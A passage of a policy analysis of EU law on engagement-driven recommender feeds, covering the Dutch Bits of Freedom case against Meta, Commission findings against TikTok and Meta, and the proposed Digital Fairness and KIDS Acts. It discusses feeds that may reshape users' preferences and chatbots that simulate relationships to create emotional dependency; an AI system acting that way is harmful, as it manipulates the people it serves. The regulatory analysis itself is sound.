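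Platforms have little reason to promote the option. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, told Australian journalists in September 2026 that engagement can fall by as much as 50% on a chronological feed, and that satisfaction also drops sharply because companies, brands and publishers crowd out everything else. In *Instagram's head says engagement falls by half without the algorithm*, Constantin (2026) replies that professional accounts post so much because the ranked feed rewarded them for it. She also points out that Australian legislators regard time on the platform as the harm, so they want engagement to fall.

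If few people use the non-profiled feed, it could be because they like the profiled one, don't know about the alternative, or find the alternative unpleasant to use. The campaign group People vs Big Tech wants profiling turned off by default, so that avoiding it doesn't depend on users finding a setting. The Act permits platforms to leave profiling on by default, which suits them.

Companies also offer milder controls. On 13 October 2026, Meta announced that Facebook users could describe their interests in their own words (Trattner, 2026, *You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?*). This lets people express a meta-preference, such as a wish to see less of something they can't resist. But Meta combines these instructions with its existing signals, and Trattner asks what happens when the two conflict. He imagines someone who reads about an illness for two weeks while a friend awaits test results.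 That person might later ask to see less about the illness, then pause at an alarming headline. If the system gives the pause more weight than the request, it will keep showing content about the illness.

### Bits of Freedom v Meta

A Dutch lawsuit has tested whether the right to choose a feed means the choice must last. In September 2025 the digital rights group Bits of Freedom sued Meta over Facebook and Instagram. It complained that the feeds not based on profiling were hard to find and lacked some of the usual functions, and that the apps went back to profiling whenever a user reopened them or moved between sections.

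The Amsterdam District Court ruled against Meta on 2 October 2025. According to Fabbri, it held that moving from one part of an app to another is not a decision to accept profiling again. The court considered the "choice fatigue" caused by making people repeat their choice contrary to Article 25 and to the purpose of Articles 27(3) and 38. It gave Meta two weeks to make the choice persistent and to make the non-profiled option easy to reach on the screens where it was hard to find. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory (2026), the order covered only users in the Netherlands and carried a penalty of EUR 100,000 a day, up to EUR 5 million.

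Meta argued that the order should lapse after the Dutch election on 29 October and that the changes would take six to twelve months. The appeal court suspended the order until the end of the year. Meta made the changes on 6 January 2026, but about 4% of users had to wait until at least mid-March.

The day before the appeal hearing in *Meta Ireland vs Bits of Freedom* (2026), Meta withdrew its objections to the finding that it had broken the law, saying it would pursue them in separate proceedings. That left the Amsterdam Court of Appeal to decide mainly on the urgency of the case and the penalty. On 10 March, the court raised the maximum penalty to EUR 10 million, because Meta could have reached the old maximum in 50 days. Bits of Freedom had asked for EUR 100 million. It also lost on a point of design, because the judges thought users would understand that a small downward arrow beside "For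 You" opens a menu of other feeds. The judges did not rule on the missing functions, since Bits of Freedom had made no claim about them.

By late August 2026, after months of testing, the group believed that Meta was complying with every order. Bits of Freedom's *Vanaf nu is de keuze aan jou, niet aan Meta* (2026) explains that this was hard to check because Meta often showed different sets of users different versions of the same screen to see which worked best. A tester who saw the old design could not tell whether it was an experiment, a bug or a breach.

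Meta has appealed to the Dutch Supreme Court, which examines whether the lower courts applied the law correctly and does not reassess the facts. Fabbri thinks a ruling for Bits of Freedom could influence how courts across the EU apply Articles 27 and 38, while a ruling for Meta might bring back the old feed. But Meta's arguments in the previous proceedings were mainly procedural, so the Supreme Court may say little about how long a user's choice has to last.

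Meta kept its old design elsewhere in the EU, according to EDRi's *Ireland investigates Meta for breaching the DSA*. The Irish media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, supervises Meta because the company's EU headquarters are in Dublin. On 5 May 2026 it opened two investigations into Meta under Articles 27 and 25. *Two investigations commenced into Meta, in respect of Facebook & Instagram* (Coimisiún na Meán, 2026) says they will examine whether users can easily select a feed that is not based on profiling, and whether the interfaces manipulate them away from it. Only the Commission can enforce Article 38, because it belongs to the special regime for the largest services.

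### Assessing and reducing systemic risks

Articles 34 and 35 apply more directly to the feed that most people use. At least once a year, and before launching any function likely to have a critical impact, a very large platform must assess the systemic risks arising from the design, functioning or use of its service. These include the spread of illegal content and negative effects on fundamental rights, civic discourse, elections, public health, minors, and people's physical and mental well-being. The platform must consider how the design of its recommender systems influences these risks.

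Article 34 does not list preference shifts as a risk, but it can cover their consequences. The electrician whose feed drew him into extreme politics would probably have no case under Article 5. If a feed pulled millions of users the same way, the effect on civic discourse could count under Article 34 even if each of them moved only slightly. The effect would still have to be negative. A regulator that treated a shift towards a lawful party as negative would be taking sides. It could more easily justify applying that label to the distorted sense of social norms in the Bluesky experiment.

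The duty to assess new functions in advance could matter for the third step if a company switched from predicting the next click to optimising over a long horizon. But the company first judges for itself whether the switch is likely to have a "critical impact", and a 1% increase in time spent may not look critical.

The platform must take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures to mitigate any risk it finds. Article 35 gives examples, including "testing and adapting" recommender systems.

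TikTok's risk report for 2025 shows how a company can follow these steps without answering the main question. TikTok acknowledges that recommendations based on past engagement may narrow what people see, and that repeated viewing may harm well-being even when every video complies with its rules. Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, finds little detail behind this admission. TikTok rates all its "online engagement risks" together, including social comparison and dangerous challenges, as medium-high before mitigation and medium afterwards. It says little about how often similar videos follow a first viewing, whether they become more extreme, or whether they keep people watching.

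TikTok's main safeguard is a set of "dispersion" models, which break up runs of videos on themes that may be harmful in large amounts. The company does not say how much repetition it allows. To justify the medium rating, it cites the removal of videos that broke its rules on self-harm and dangerous challenges. Isola points out that dispersion applies to videos that don't break the rules, so the number of removals doesn't measure whether a user still gets a fifth video on the same theme. She also objects that TikTok measures its user controls by how many people adopt them rather than by their effect. In November 2026 the Commission reached the preliminary view that TikTok had neither assessed nor reduced these risks adequately.

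The reports also affect what regulators know. Article 35(2) requires the board of national regulators, together with the Commission, to publish a yearly overview of the most prominent risks. The second overview is dated 1 July (European Board for Digital Services, 2026). *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures* (2026) says the first drew on the platforms' own assessments, and criticises how that overview describes both risks and remedies. If no platform measures whether its feed changes users' tastes, an overview based on the platforms' assessments can't report it.

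### Auditors and researchers

Article 37 requires very large platforms to pay for an independent audit every year. According to the law firm Freshfields, auditors evaluate how adequate and effective the platform's measures are and how transparent its algorithms are. The auditors can demand all relevant data. They give an overall opinion that is positive, positive with comments, or negative. A platform that rejects one of their recommendations must explain why.

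The accountancy firm KPMG counts 17 platforms and two search engines in the first round of audits, for 2023/24, and six more platforms designated during 2024. Two of those six, the shopping site Temu and the pornography site XNXX, had not published an audit report by December 2025.

An audit checks compliance, so even a thorough one may not test any step of Russell's argument. An auditor could confirm that TikTok's dispersion models run every day without learning whether they protect anyone. To investigate the third step, she would have to go through the company's A/B tests.

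Outside researchers could do the same under Article 40. It gives them access to data already public on a platform, such as view counts. Researchers who pass a regulator's vetting can also request internal data to study systemic risks. The detailed rules for internal data took effect on 29 October 2025, and one recital gives A/B test results as an example of what researchers may request. With those results and records of what each user saw, a team could examine whether a company's tests had favoured feeds that changed users.

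Platforms can ask a regulator to amend a data request on grounds of security or trade secrets. The article also covers only existing data, so it doesn't oblige a company to run a new experiment, such as the year-long comparison that would test whether feeds make people more predictable.

Access to public data has already led to disputes. In October 2025, the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok had failed to give researchers adequate access. TikTok replied that the duty is in tension with the GDPR (Daher, 2026, *TikTok to challenge "categorically false" DSA addictive design findings*). Two months later, the Commission fined X, partly for obstructing researchers. Internal data is more sensitive, so companies are likely to resist sharing it at least as hard.

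### Whether the duties can reach the objective

Many of these duties, including those in Articles 27 and 38, do not change the recommender's objective. A user who reads the terms and conditions learns that watch time matters, and one who switches to the non-profiled feed avoids personalisation. For everyone else, the system keeps training for the same reward. The two articles exert at most indirect pressure on that objective. If Mosseri's figure is right and enough people switched, Instagram would have to make its ranked feed more attractive to the users it was losing.

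The risk duties, by contrast, apply to whatever in the design causes the risk. If engagement-based ranking harmed teenagers' mental health and milder measures had failed, the Commission could find that a platform had to change what it optimised to mitigate the risk effectively. For instance, the platform might give watch time less weight for users under 18, or reward videos that those users later say were worth their time. In its preliminary findings against TikTok and Meta, the Commission has already listed personalised recommender systems among the features at fault.

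Proportionality limits how far this can go. Commenting on the TikTok case, the law firm Slaughter and May asks whether the Commission may legitimately force a platform to redesign itself when the first effect could be to destroy its value to creators and advertisers, and what the Commission would have to prove. An A/B test could show within weeks that giving watch time less weight reduces scrolling at night, but showing that the change protects people's tastes would take far longer. A new objective can also have drawbacks, such as the loss of opposing political views that Milli and colleagues found.

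Fabbri suspects that the Commission will avoid prescribing what a lawful feed looks like, because platforms could easily challenge its view on technical grounds. It may prefer to tell a company that its design breaks the law and wait for the company to propose another. The company's engineers would then choose the new objective, and the Commission would have to judge it by its effects on users.

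## How the Commission has applied these duties to TikTok and Meta

By early November 2026 the Commission had not made a final decision on whether ranking a feed by engagement breaks the Digital Services Act, but it had sent preliminary findings to TikTok and Meta. The latest findings concerned the ranking itself.

The first engagement case the Commission closed was a simpler one about a reward programme, and it did not test how TikTok ranks videos. TikTok launched the programme in France and Spain in April 2024 through a smaller app, TikTok Lite. Users earned points towards gift cards by watching and liking videos. The Commission opened proceedings because TikTok had not assessed the risks beforehand, and the company suspended the programme within days. On 5 August 2024 the Commission accepted TikTok's binding commitments to withdraw the programme from the EU and not to replace it with a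 similar one.

The Commission had already opened a wider investigation of TikTok on 19 February 2024. It covers addictive design and the "rabbit hole effect", according to a Commission press release reproduced on IT-Online. Some other parts of the case have little to do with ranking, such as a dispute over advertising transparency that TikTok settled with commitments in December 2025. In July 2026 the Commission objected that minors could make their accounts public, which also allowed the feed to recommend videos by 16- and 17-year-olds to any user (IDPC's *European Commission preliminary finds TikTok in breach of Digital Services Act* (2026)).

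### TikTok's addictive design

On 6 February 2026 the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok had neither properly assessed nor sufficiently reduced the risks of infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and its highly personalised recommender system. The alleged mechanism is mainly habit. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) states that a constant supply of new videos rewards users, feeds the urge to keep scrolling and puts the brain into "autopilot mode". According to research the Commission cites, this may cause compulsive behaviour and weaken self-control.

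The Commission relied on TikTok's risk reports, internal data and documents, and answers to several requests for information, as well as the scientific literature and interviews with experts, including some in behavioural addiction. It says TikTok ignored important signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spend on the app at night and how often people open it.

TikTok seems to have had figures of this kind. *Measuring Risk* (Chapman and Steinberg, 2026) compares the company's EU risk reports with documents from American lawsuits. Internal TikTok studies found that 19% of users aged 13 to 15, and 25% of those aged 16 and 17, were active between midnight and 5 a.m. The lawsuit documents call for some caution because most of those released so far support the plaintiffs, some are several years old, and some cover only American users.

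They also help explain a second complaint from the Commission, which considers TikTok's screen-time tools too easy to dismiss and its parental controls too demanding of parents' time and skill. According to the court documents, TikTok's leadership would accept a drop of up to 5% in time spent when it introduced screen-time tools for groups such as minors and excessive users. For a teenager at the 90th percentile, who spent about 242 minutes a day on the app, 5% was about 12 minutes. One of the plaintiffs' experts put the measured effect on minors at about 10 minutes on weekdays and 15 at weekends.

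This is better evidence for the first step of Russell's argument than TikTok's public description of its ranking. TikTok was willing to give up some engagement but limited how much. A/B tests run under such a rule screen out any safeguard that reduces engagement by more than the limit, however effective it is, but they don't necessarily favour a feed that changes people's tastes.

The Commission said TikTok needed to change the basic design of its service, for example by disabling infinite scroll over time, adapting the recommender system, and adding effective breaks, including at night. According to the Irish broadcaster RTÉ, officials also told journalists that TikTok's advertising income depended on keeping people on the platform for as long as possible.

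TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" and promised to challenge them by every available means. Its parent company, ByteDance, had hoped for sales of up to $186 billion in 2025 (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*). A Commission fine based on that figure could reach about $11 billion.

### Facebook and Instagram

The Commission made similar allegations against Meta on 10 July 2026, after an investigation that began on 16 May 2024. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026) lists the same four features as the February case. The Commission considered that Meta had not adequately assessed how these features affect users' physical and mental well-being, and that its existing safeguards did not seem to reduce the risk enough. A separate finding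 in April concerned children under 13 getting onto both platforms.

Meta's internal research somewhat supports the complaint about safeguards. Before launching an optional feature that reminds teenagers to take a break, Meta predicted that 99% of them wouldn't use it. Chapman and Steinberg report that the prediction was accurate. They found that, of the Meta and TikTok safety tools for which the lawsuits revealed figures, many were used by fewer than 2% of minors.

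A company can't expect an optional tool to protect teenagers in general when it predicts that almost none will turn it on, although the few who do may be those who need it most. The Commission therefore wants Meta to switch off autoplay and infinite scroll by default and introduce effective screen-time breaks. It also wants Meta to make its recommender system "less engagement-oriented", in the translation used by Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026).

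That last request concerns the aim of the feed as well as the controls around it. It is also the most vulnerable to a legal challenge. A Verfassungsblog article calls the legal basis of the July finding contestable and says the announcement is easier to understand as strategy and symbolism. Meta could accept that the Act lets the Commission require it to reduce risks to teenagers, but deny that the Act lets the Commission decide how much weight a ranking formula gives to engagement. The outcome may depend on whether Meta can show that a milder change would work as well.

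The finding carried no penalty, and Meta then entered the defence phase of the case, according to PPC Land.

### The rabbit hole in the For You feed

On 6 November 2026 the Commission addressed how TikTok's main feed selects videos. It objected that the more a user interacts with one type of content, the more of it the feed recommends. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* says this can be harmful when the repeated videos concern, for example, sadness, isolation or body image, and that minors and vulnerable adults are especially at risk.

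A teenager might watch several weight-loss videos to the end because they upset her. TikTok's system would treat those views as what the Commission calls "positive signs of interest" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *European Commission Preliminarily Finds TikTok's For You Feed Breaches Digital Services Act*, 2026) and recommend more. Even deliberate responses can be misleading evidence of interest. The German campaign group Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie points out in *EU-Kommission entdeckt bei TikTok das Kaninchenloch* (2026) that people like or share videos to draw attention to a problem, and save them to criticise later.

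Investigators deliberately excluded videos that were illegal or broke TikTok's own rules. They looked at trends such as "what I eat in a day" and "SkinnyTok", whose videos can seem harmless individually. In *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* (Martin, 2026), an official says that watching hundreds or even thousands of similar videos in a row harms people's mental well-being. Excluding prohibited videos keeps the case separate from arguments about censorship, because TikTok could comply without deleting anything.

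The Commission obtained internal documents and data, and analysed about 20,000 videos with psychologists, psychiatrists and experts in system design. It has kept its testing methods secret so that platforms can't prepare for them. TikTok can examine the case file, but outside researchers can't yet judge how often the investigators found rabbit holes, or how much of the repetition came from the feed rather than from what people searched for. The scripted accounts that Pecher and colleagues ran on TikTok drifted towards neutral material on vaccines and climate change, so a pattern found in videos about body image may not hold for videos about politics.

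TikTok already has several ways to interrupt a run of similar videos, but the Commission finds all of them too weak. TikTok's models for diversifying the feed don't reduce repetition enough. Refreshing the feed helps only briefly, officials said, and the "not interested" button stops working after a while. The Commission says this is because the algorithm prioritizes viewing time over a user's request to see less of something.

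The Commission wants TikTok to rely more on what users explicitly say they want, stop using viewing time as an indicator for recommendations, make controls easier to find and use, and test the algorithm regularly. Officials described this as the first time EU regulators had directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based recommendation system. The November case against TikTok was entirely about the recommender, whereas in its July finding against Meta the Commission had asked for a change to the recommender as one of several remedies for addictive design.

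TikTok said the Commission's statements were "fundamentally inaccurate" and misrepresented the platform's architecture. The company said it gives users direct and intuitive control over what they see. It can now reply formally, and the Commission must consult the board of national regulators. A fine could follow in 2027, according to AsiaOne's *EU charges TikTok over harmful algorithmic 'rabbit hole' effects* (2026).

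The Commission can act sooner, because the Digital Services Act permits temporary measures during an investigation if users are in danger of serious harm, as the Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie notes. The Commission hadn't ordered any when it announced the finding. Its investigation of rabbit holes on Instagram, open since May 2024, also hadn't produced a preliminary finding by then, although officials acknowledged that other platforms have the same problem.

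### What TikTok measured in its risk report

TikTok had anticipated much of this complaint in its 2025 risk report, which lists "Concentrated Content", its term for repeated exposure to similar videos, among the possible causes of harm to minors and adults. For adults, TikTok says the risks may arise from "the way some Adult Users use the Platform". That wording attributes the risks to users' habits, whereas Article 34 requires the company to consider how its recommender system contributes to them.

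The report gives limited information on how TikTok examined what users were shown after a first viewing. Isola writes that this makes it difficult to reconstruct how the company assessed the harm from rabbit holes. The single rating for all "online engagement risks" adds to the difficulty, because it could have improved if TikTok had made dangerous challenges rarer but left repetition unchanged.

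The figures in the report don't fill the gap, because none of them shows what appeared in anyone's feed. The company counted 2,619,937 EU users filtering hashtags or keywords in March 2025, but a user could filter a dozen words and still see the same theme under other names. Between July 2024 and March 2025, following user reports, the company removed 20,766 videos under its policy on suicide and self-harm and 57,325 under its policy on dangerous activities and challenges. Isola's objection to judging safeguards by take-up and removals applies to all three numbers.

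A better measure would begin with users who had just watched two videos on a sensitive theme. TikTok could record how many of their next 50 recommendations were on that theme, how long the run of such videos lasted, and whether it ended when they pressed "not interested". It could then compare users who had the safeguard with a randomly chosen group who didn't.

TikTok has apparently had such a group. An internal review reported by Bloomberg found that the company had put about 10% of its users in a control group and withheld from them changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. The group included a 16-year-old American who took his own life in 2022, after seeing a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. American senators demanded answers from the company in August 2026. Comparing the groups could show whether the safeguard worked, which the public risk report leaves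 out. It would also raise an ethical question about how long a company may withhold a safeguard it has reason to think is effective.

Slaughter and May object to the law itself, saying that Articles 34 and 35 rely on "self-incrimination" because a company must explain why its service is dangerous and then let the Commission decide whether it has done enough. TikTok's case gives the objection some force, because the Commission noted that the company had identified some of the problems in its own reports. A frank report can therefore be used as evidence against the company, but a vague one is also risky, since failing to analyse a danger is itself a breach and the Commission can demand the internal data anyway. Publishing results from control groups would give a company a stronger defence than publishing the number of people who used a filter.

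### More of the same without a change of taste

Russell's argument is about a system that changes users so that they click more. The November finding describes something simpler, which we can reproduce in a calculation where the user's tastes never change.

Suppose a girl watches 60% of dieting videos to the end and 30% of everything else. Dieting videos make up 10% of her feed on the first day. Each night, the system sets the next day's mixture in proportion to the videos she finished. On the first day, for every 100 videos shown, she finishes 6 about dieting and 27 about other things, so dieting videos make up 6 ÷ 33, or 18%, of the second day's feed. The ratio of dieting videos to other videos doubles each day:

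| Day | Dieting videos : other videos | Share of the feed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 : 9 | 10% |
| 2 | 2 : 9 | 18% |
| 3 | 4 : 9 | 31% |
| 4 | 8 : 9 | 47% |
| 5 | 16 : 9 | 64% |
| 6 | 32 : 9 | 78% |

By the sixth day, nearly four in five of her videos are about dieting, although she is as likely to finish one as she was at the start. The example leaves out diversification and boredom, which would slow the process, but it shows that a rabbit hole can form when a feed only follows an existing interest or weakness.

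The feed might also strengthen her interest. If she had finished 60% of dieting videos on the first day and 80% by the sixth, the share would have risen even faster. That would fit the drift Dean and Morgenstern modelled, but still wouldn't show that training had selected for changing her.

The Commission's public allegations match the five steps only in part:

| Step | Addictive design, February and July | Rabbit holes, November |
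|---|---|---|
| 1. The system maximises engagement | Largely alleged: the Commission criticises the personalised feeds and wants Meta's to aim less at engagement | Largely alleged: viewing time outweighs users' stated wishes |
| 2. What it shows changes preferences | Compulsive use and weaker self-control, but no new tastes | Damage to mental health, but no new tastes |
| 3. Training finds and uses that influence | No allegation | No allegation |
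| 4. The change makes users more predictable | No allegation | No allegation |
| 5. More predictable means more extreme, which harms people | Harm to well-being only | Harm from repetition, without a claim that videos become more extreme |

Even the first step needs qualifying, because the ranking may use viewing time only as an input and not as the reward it maximizes. An official said the November case was "addressing a business model" built primarily on engagement. That goes further than the Commission's description of the signals. The Commission may have proof in its internal documents, but it hasn't published any.

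The second step is close to the harms the Commission alleges, because poor self-control and a worse body image can outlast a session. Both are changes in a person, but not necessarily in what she wants. The Commission's case doesn't depend on whether the videos gave the girl a new wish to be thinner or made her feel worse about an old one.

Finding evidence for the third and fourth steps would require a different investigation. One official said the team "didn't really need access to the exact algorithm". That is reasonable if the aim is to show that TikTok repeatedly shows potentially harmful videos and that its safeguards don't prevent this. The same approach would not establish why training favoured those videos, or whether a year of viewing had made anyone easier to predict.

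The remedy also reflects a more optimistic view of users than Russell's. By asking TikTok to give more weight to explicit preferences, the Commission assumes that people still know what they want and that their feeds don't reflect it. Milli and colleagues found some support for this on Twitter, where users didn't prefer the political posts the ranking algorithm selected for them. But if a feed had already changed its users as thoroughly as Russell fears, they would ask for the same videos it was recommending. More control would therefore help users who want to escape the rabbit hole, but not those who have come to prefer its videos.

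Removing viewing time from the recommendations could still weaken the third step, even if nobody had proved that this step was happening. A ranking model that isn't rewarded for extra minutes is less likely to favour videos that make people watch longer next month. But TikTok could keep comparing versions of the feed by total time spent or by how many users return. Those A/B tests, though separate from the ranking model, might then select for the same influence, as Russell warned in his endnote. To prevent this, the Commission would have to examine the measures TikTok uses to choose between versions as well as the signals it uses to rank videos.

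## What the proposals of autumn 2026 would add

The Commission had to base its accusations of addictive design against TikTok and Meta on general duties to assess and reduce risks. Two bills it proposed in 2026, the EU KIDS Act on 17 September and the Digital Fairness Act on 11 November, would put the term "addictive design" into EU law. They are the first EU legislative texts to use it in their operative provisions, the articles that create obligations, according to *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026). In August 2025 the term still had no official legal definition, according to *Digital Fairness Act Unpacked* (2025), a guide by the law firm Osborne Clarke.

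Both texts are proposals and will bind nobody unless the European Parliament and the Council agree on them. Their wording could change as much as that of Article 5 of the AI Act did.

### Staying on a service as a commercial decision

The Digital Fairness Act would repeal the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 and carry its substance into a regulation (European Commission, *Digital Fairness Act*, 2026). The directive protects the average consumer's "transactional decisions", a phrase that suggests buying and selling. Article 3(3) of the proposal would clarify that these decisions include continuing to use a service. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) describes this as writing into law an interpretation that had already emerged under the directive.

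Suppose a woman opens a free video app at 10 p.m., planning to watch for twenty minutes. Each clip starts as the last one ends, and she watches until 11:30. Although she has bought nothing, an authority could treat her continued watching as a decision and ask whether the app used unfair means to obtain it. The authority would not have to prove significant harm, which Article 5 of the AI Act would require.

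The change would bring the first step of Russell's argument into consumer law, because the way a company gains engagement could break the law even if the user pays nothing. It would cover the second step less well. If a year of clips has given the woman a taste for boxing, she may stay because she wants to watch boxing. The authority would then have to work out what she would have decided with her old tastes, which would again require a baseline.

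### Manipulative interfaces

Article 10(1) would ban traders' online interfaces that are likely to deceive or manipulate consumers, or otherwise materially distort their economic behaviour. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) points out that the wording comes from Article 25 of the Digital Services Act. The ban would have no exemption for practices that consumer or data protection law already covers, and it would apply to every trader with an online interface, including streaming services and shops as well as social networks.

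An annex would also list ten deceptive designs that are unlawful in all circumstances. They include fake notifications, deliberately complicated ways of refusing, and repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision. An authority that found one of these would not have to show that the design had influenced anyone.

It is unclear under the ban, as under Article 25, whether the choice of clips is part of the "interface". If it isn't, an authority couldn't use the ban against a feed that manipulates people through what it recommends. The proposal's rules on personalisation don't cover ordinary recommended videos, because Article 12 restricts profiling used to target advertisements and Article 13 restricts profiling used to set prices.

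### Addictive features and the off-switch

Article 17 deals with features that can encourage compulsive or excessive use. In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) writes that its examples include autoplay, uninterrupted scrolling, engagement streaks and certain interactions with AI. A streak counts consecutive days of use and resets to zero if the user misses one. Domínguez de Olazábal does not list personalised recommendation. In early 2025 the Commission's justice department was considering a right to opt out of algorithm-driven recommendations, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Major technology companies and industry associations engaged in lobbying efforts*.

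The main duty is to let users switch such features off. Autoplay could therefore stay on for an adult until she turned it off. Even after that, the company could still rank her clips by predicted watch time and train its model on what she watched.

The switch could still help her. In the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, a user who watches nine very "moreish" clips gains a net benefit of only 1, because four of the nine hold her after she has had enough. If turning off autoplay lowered the chance that a clip hooks her from 0.8 to 0.5, she would watch six clips and gain 4. But a system still rewarded for watch time would be rewarded for finding clips that hook her without autoplay, which would push the chance back up. A recommender can therefore undo the effect of an interface rule if its objective stays the same.

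The effect on the company also depends heavily on the default setting. Suppose autoplay accounts for a fifth of each person's viewing. If it is on by default and 5% of adults turn it off, total viewing falls by 1%. If it is off by default and half of adults turn it on, viewing falls by 10%. A company could make up the 1% loss with one improvement to its ranking, such as the one Meta made to Reels.

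Articles 10 and 17 would let the Commission widen these rules later through delegated acts, which it adopts itself under powers given by the legislature. It might try to add personalised ranking to the features in Article 17. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog expects disputes over how far such powers can go under Article 10, because only the legislature may decide the essential elements of a law. A company that depends on its feed for revenue would surely raise the same objection to so large an addition to Article 17.

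### Enforcement by the Commission

Any breach of the new digital chapter, which contains Article 17, would be unfair in itself. An authority could therefore punish a platform for failing to provide an off-switch without showing how the average consumer would have behaved. Sibony and colleagues also list a ban on conduct that undermines compliance with the chapter, including through interface design. This ban could apply to a platform that provided the switch but hid it under six menus.

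National authorities enforce consumer law today. The proposal would let the Commission pursue "widespread infringements with a Union dimension" and impose fines of up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover, the same maximum as under the Digital Services Act. According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, this is the real reason for replacing a directive with a regulation, since the Commission can enforce only rules that apply directly. The Commission's new powers also depend on a separate proposal about cooperation between consumer authorities. The rules would apply 12 months after the law enters into force, which the blog calls short for redesigning interfaces across the whole consumer internet.

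### Feeds shown to minors

The KIDS Act ("Keeping Internet Digital Spaces Accountable and Trustworthy") would go further for people under 18. One of its aims, according to the European Commission's *Proposal for EU KIDS Act*, is to protect minors from risky digital services and AI systems. Platforms open to minors already have a general duty under Article 28 of the Digital Services Act to keep them safe. Guidelines from July 2025 suggest ways to do this, such as adapting recommender systems to show less harmful content. Galissaire (2026) explains in *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU’s Digital Rulebook?* that the KIDS Act would turn some of those suggestions into binding rules.

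Article 9, the central rule on addictive design, would prohibit social networks and video platforms from being designed or operated in ways "intended or likely" to make minors use them compulsively or excessively. It lists autoplay and endless feeds without meaningful breaks, notifications that prompt minors to return, rewards for posting or livestreaming, and mechanisms that take away a benefit if users don't return regularly.

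Because the test uses the word "likely", regulators would not have to settle whose purpose counts, which is disputed under Article 5 of the AI Act. They would also not have to show significant harm or an impaired decision. Since the test covers how a platform operates as well as its design, a regulator could argue that training a teenager's feed to maximise watch time is itself likely to cause excessive use. The test would then apply to the feed's training objective. A platform would answer that the examples are about presentation and rewards, and that a feed can rank by watch time and still pause every twenty minutes.

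Article 9 limits how much minors use a service, but not how the service changes their tastes. A feed that kept a girl watching football until two in the morning would breach it, but a feed that shifted her interest from football to dieting in forty minutes a day might comply.

Chapter III of the Act, which contains Article 9, also regulates recommender systems. All the chapter's duties apply unless the platform has established that the user is over 18. An adult who never proves her age would therefore get the protected version, whereas the Digital Fairness Act would only offer her a switch.

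Under other, age-based rules, nobody under 15 could open an account on a social network or video-sharing platform with certain risky features. According to Dreyer's *Der geplante EU KIDS Act*, these include recommendations based on profiling, recommendations from outside a user's subscriptions, and designs that reward heavy use. Any one of these features would trigger the ban, and Dreyer finds that every large platform now has at least one. The Act thus treats profiling as a risk whatever the videos are about, but this age limit would not forbid profiling in the feeds of 16-year-olds.

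Parents could set up a restricted account for a child of 13 or 14, with a limit of one hour a day that parents could shorten but not extend. That limit would cut viewing by three quarters for a teenager at the 90th percentile of TikTok use in the American court documents. But the platform could still benefit if its feed used that hour to make the child keener to return the next day.

For children under 13, video platforms made for younger users could offer limited access through a parent's account, with recommendations and search turned off. No recommender system could then learn about the child and change what she wants. But the age limits apply only to accounts, so a child who watches YouTube without logging in would have only the general design rules to protect her.

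A European Parliament committee report had called for a more direct measure, a ban on engagement-based recommender algorithms for minors. It also called for recommender systems not to show minors content based on profiling, according to SCL's *European Parliament committee calls for new EU measures*. Banning engagement-based algorithms would change what the system is trained to do, and no one would have to prove that watch time leads to excessive use.

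### Chatbots that act like friends

Both proposals also cover software that keeps people talking by imitating a relationship. The KIDS Act would bar AI companions that minors can use from simulating relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". Roeingh (2026) notes in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?* that this duty extends to general conversational chatbots. For adults, a draft of the Digital Fairness Act leaked shortly before publication covered AI systems that prolong interaction by simulating relationships, according to *欧盟拟向“成瘾设计”开刀* (2026), a report on the Chinese financial site 东方财富网. The "certain AI interactions" in Article 17 are presumably these simulated relationships. If so, adults would be able to turn them off.

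Emotional dependency is the closest thing in the two proposals to a preference shift. A dependent teenager has come to want the chatbot's company, and that desire outlasts any one conversation. The rule is also preventive, since a provider must avoid designs that are likely to cause such dependency.

Roeingh asks when engagement becomes dependency, and how a provider can test for harm that may emerge only over time. A two-week trial would probably miss such harm. A longer trial would mean giving some teenagers a chatbot that the company suspects of making them dependent, which raises the same ethical problem as TikTok's control group.

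### What each rule would act on

The table sorts the main rules by whether they act on the training objective, the interface or only the user's settings.

| Proposed rule | What it acts on | Steps of Russell's argument |
|---|---|---|
| Digital Fairness Act, Article 10: no manipulative interfaces | The interface | 2, if ranking counts as part of the interface |
| Digital Fairness Act, Article 17: off-switch for addictive features | The user's settings | 1, for people who use the switch |
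| KIDS Act, Article 9: no design likely to cause excessive use | The interface, and perhaps the objective | 1, and 5 through harm from overuse |
| KIDS Act, minimum age of 15 | Who may have an account | 1 to 5, for children kept off the platform |
| KIDS Act, recommendations off for under-13s | The recommender system itself | 1 to 4, within the protected service |
| KIDS Act, no simulated relationships that create dependency | The chatbot's behaviour | 2, though for chatbots rather than feeds |

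None of these rules would require a company to find out whether its training rewards changes in users, which is the third step. For adults, the rules would not cover the fourth step either, because a feed would not break Article 10 or Article 17 just by making them more predictable.

### Whether addictive design needs clinical proof

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, calls addictive design a made-up category. ITIF (2026) argues that social media addiction is not a recognised disorder, that nobody can diagnose it, and that the Commission could cite no clinical evidence that the listed features cause addiction. It adds that a definition based on "compulsive" or "excessive" use raises the question of whether books and television are addictive too.

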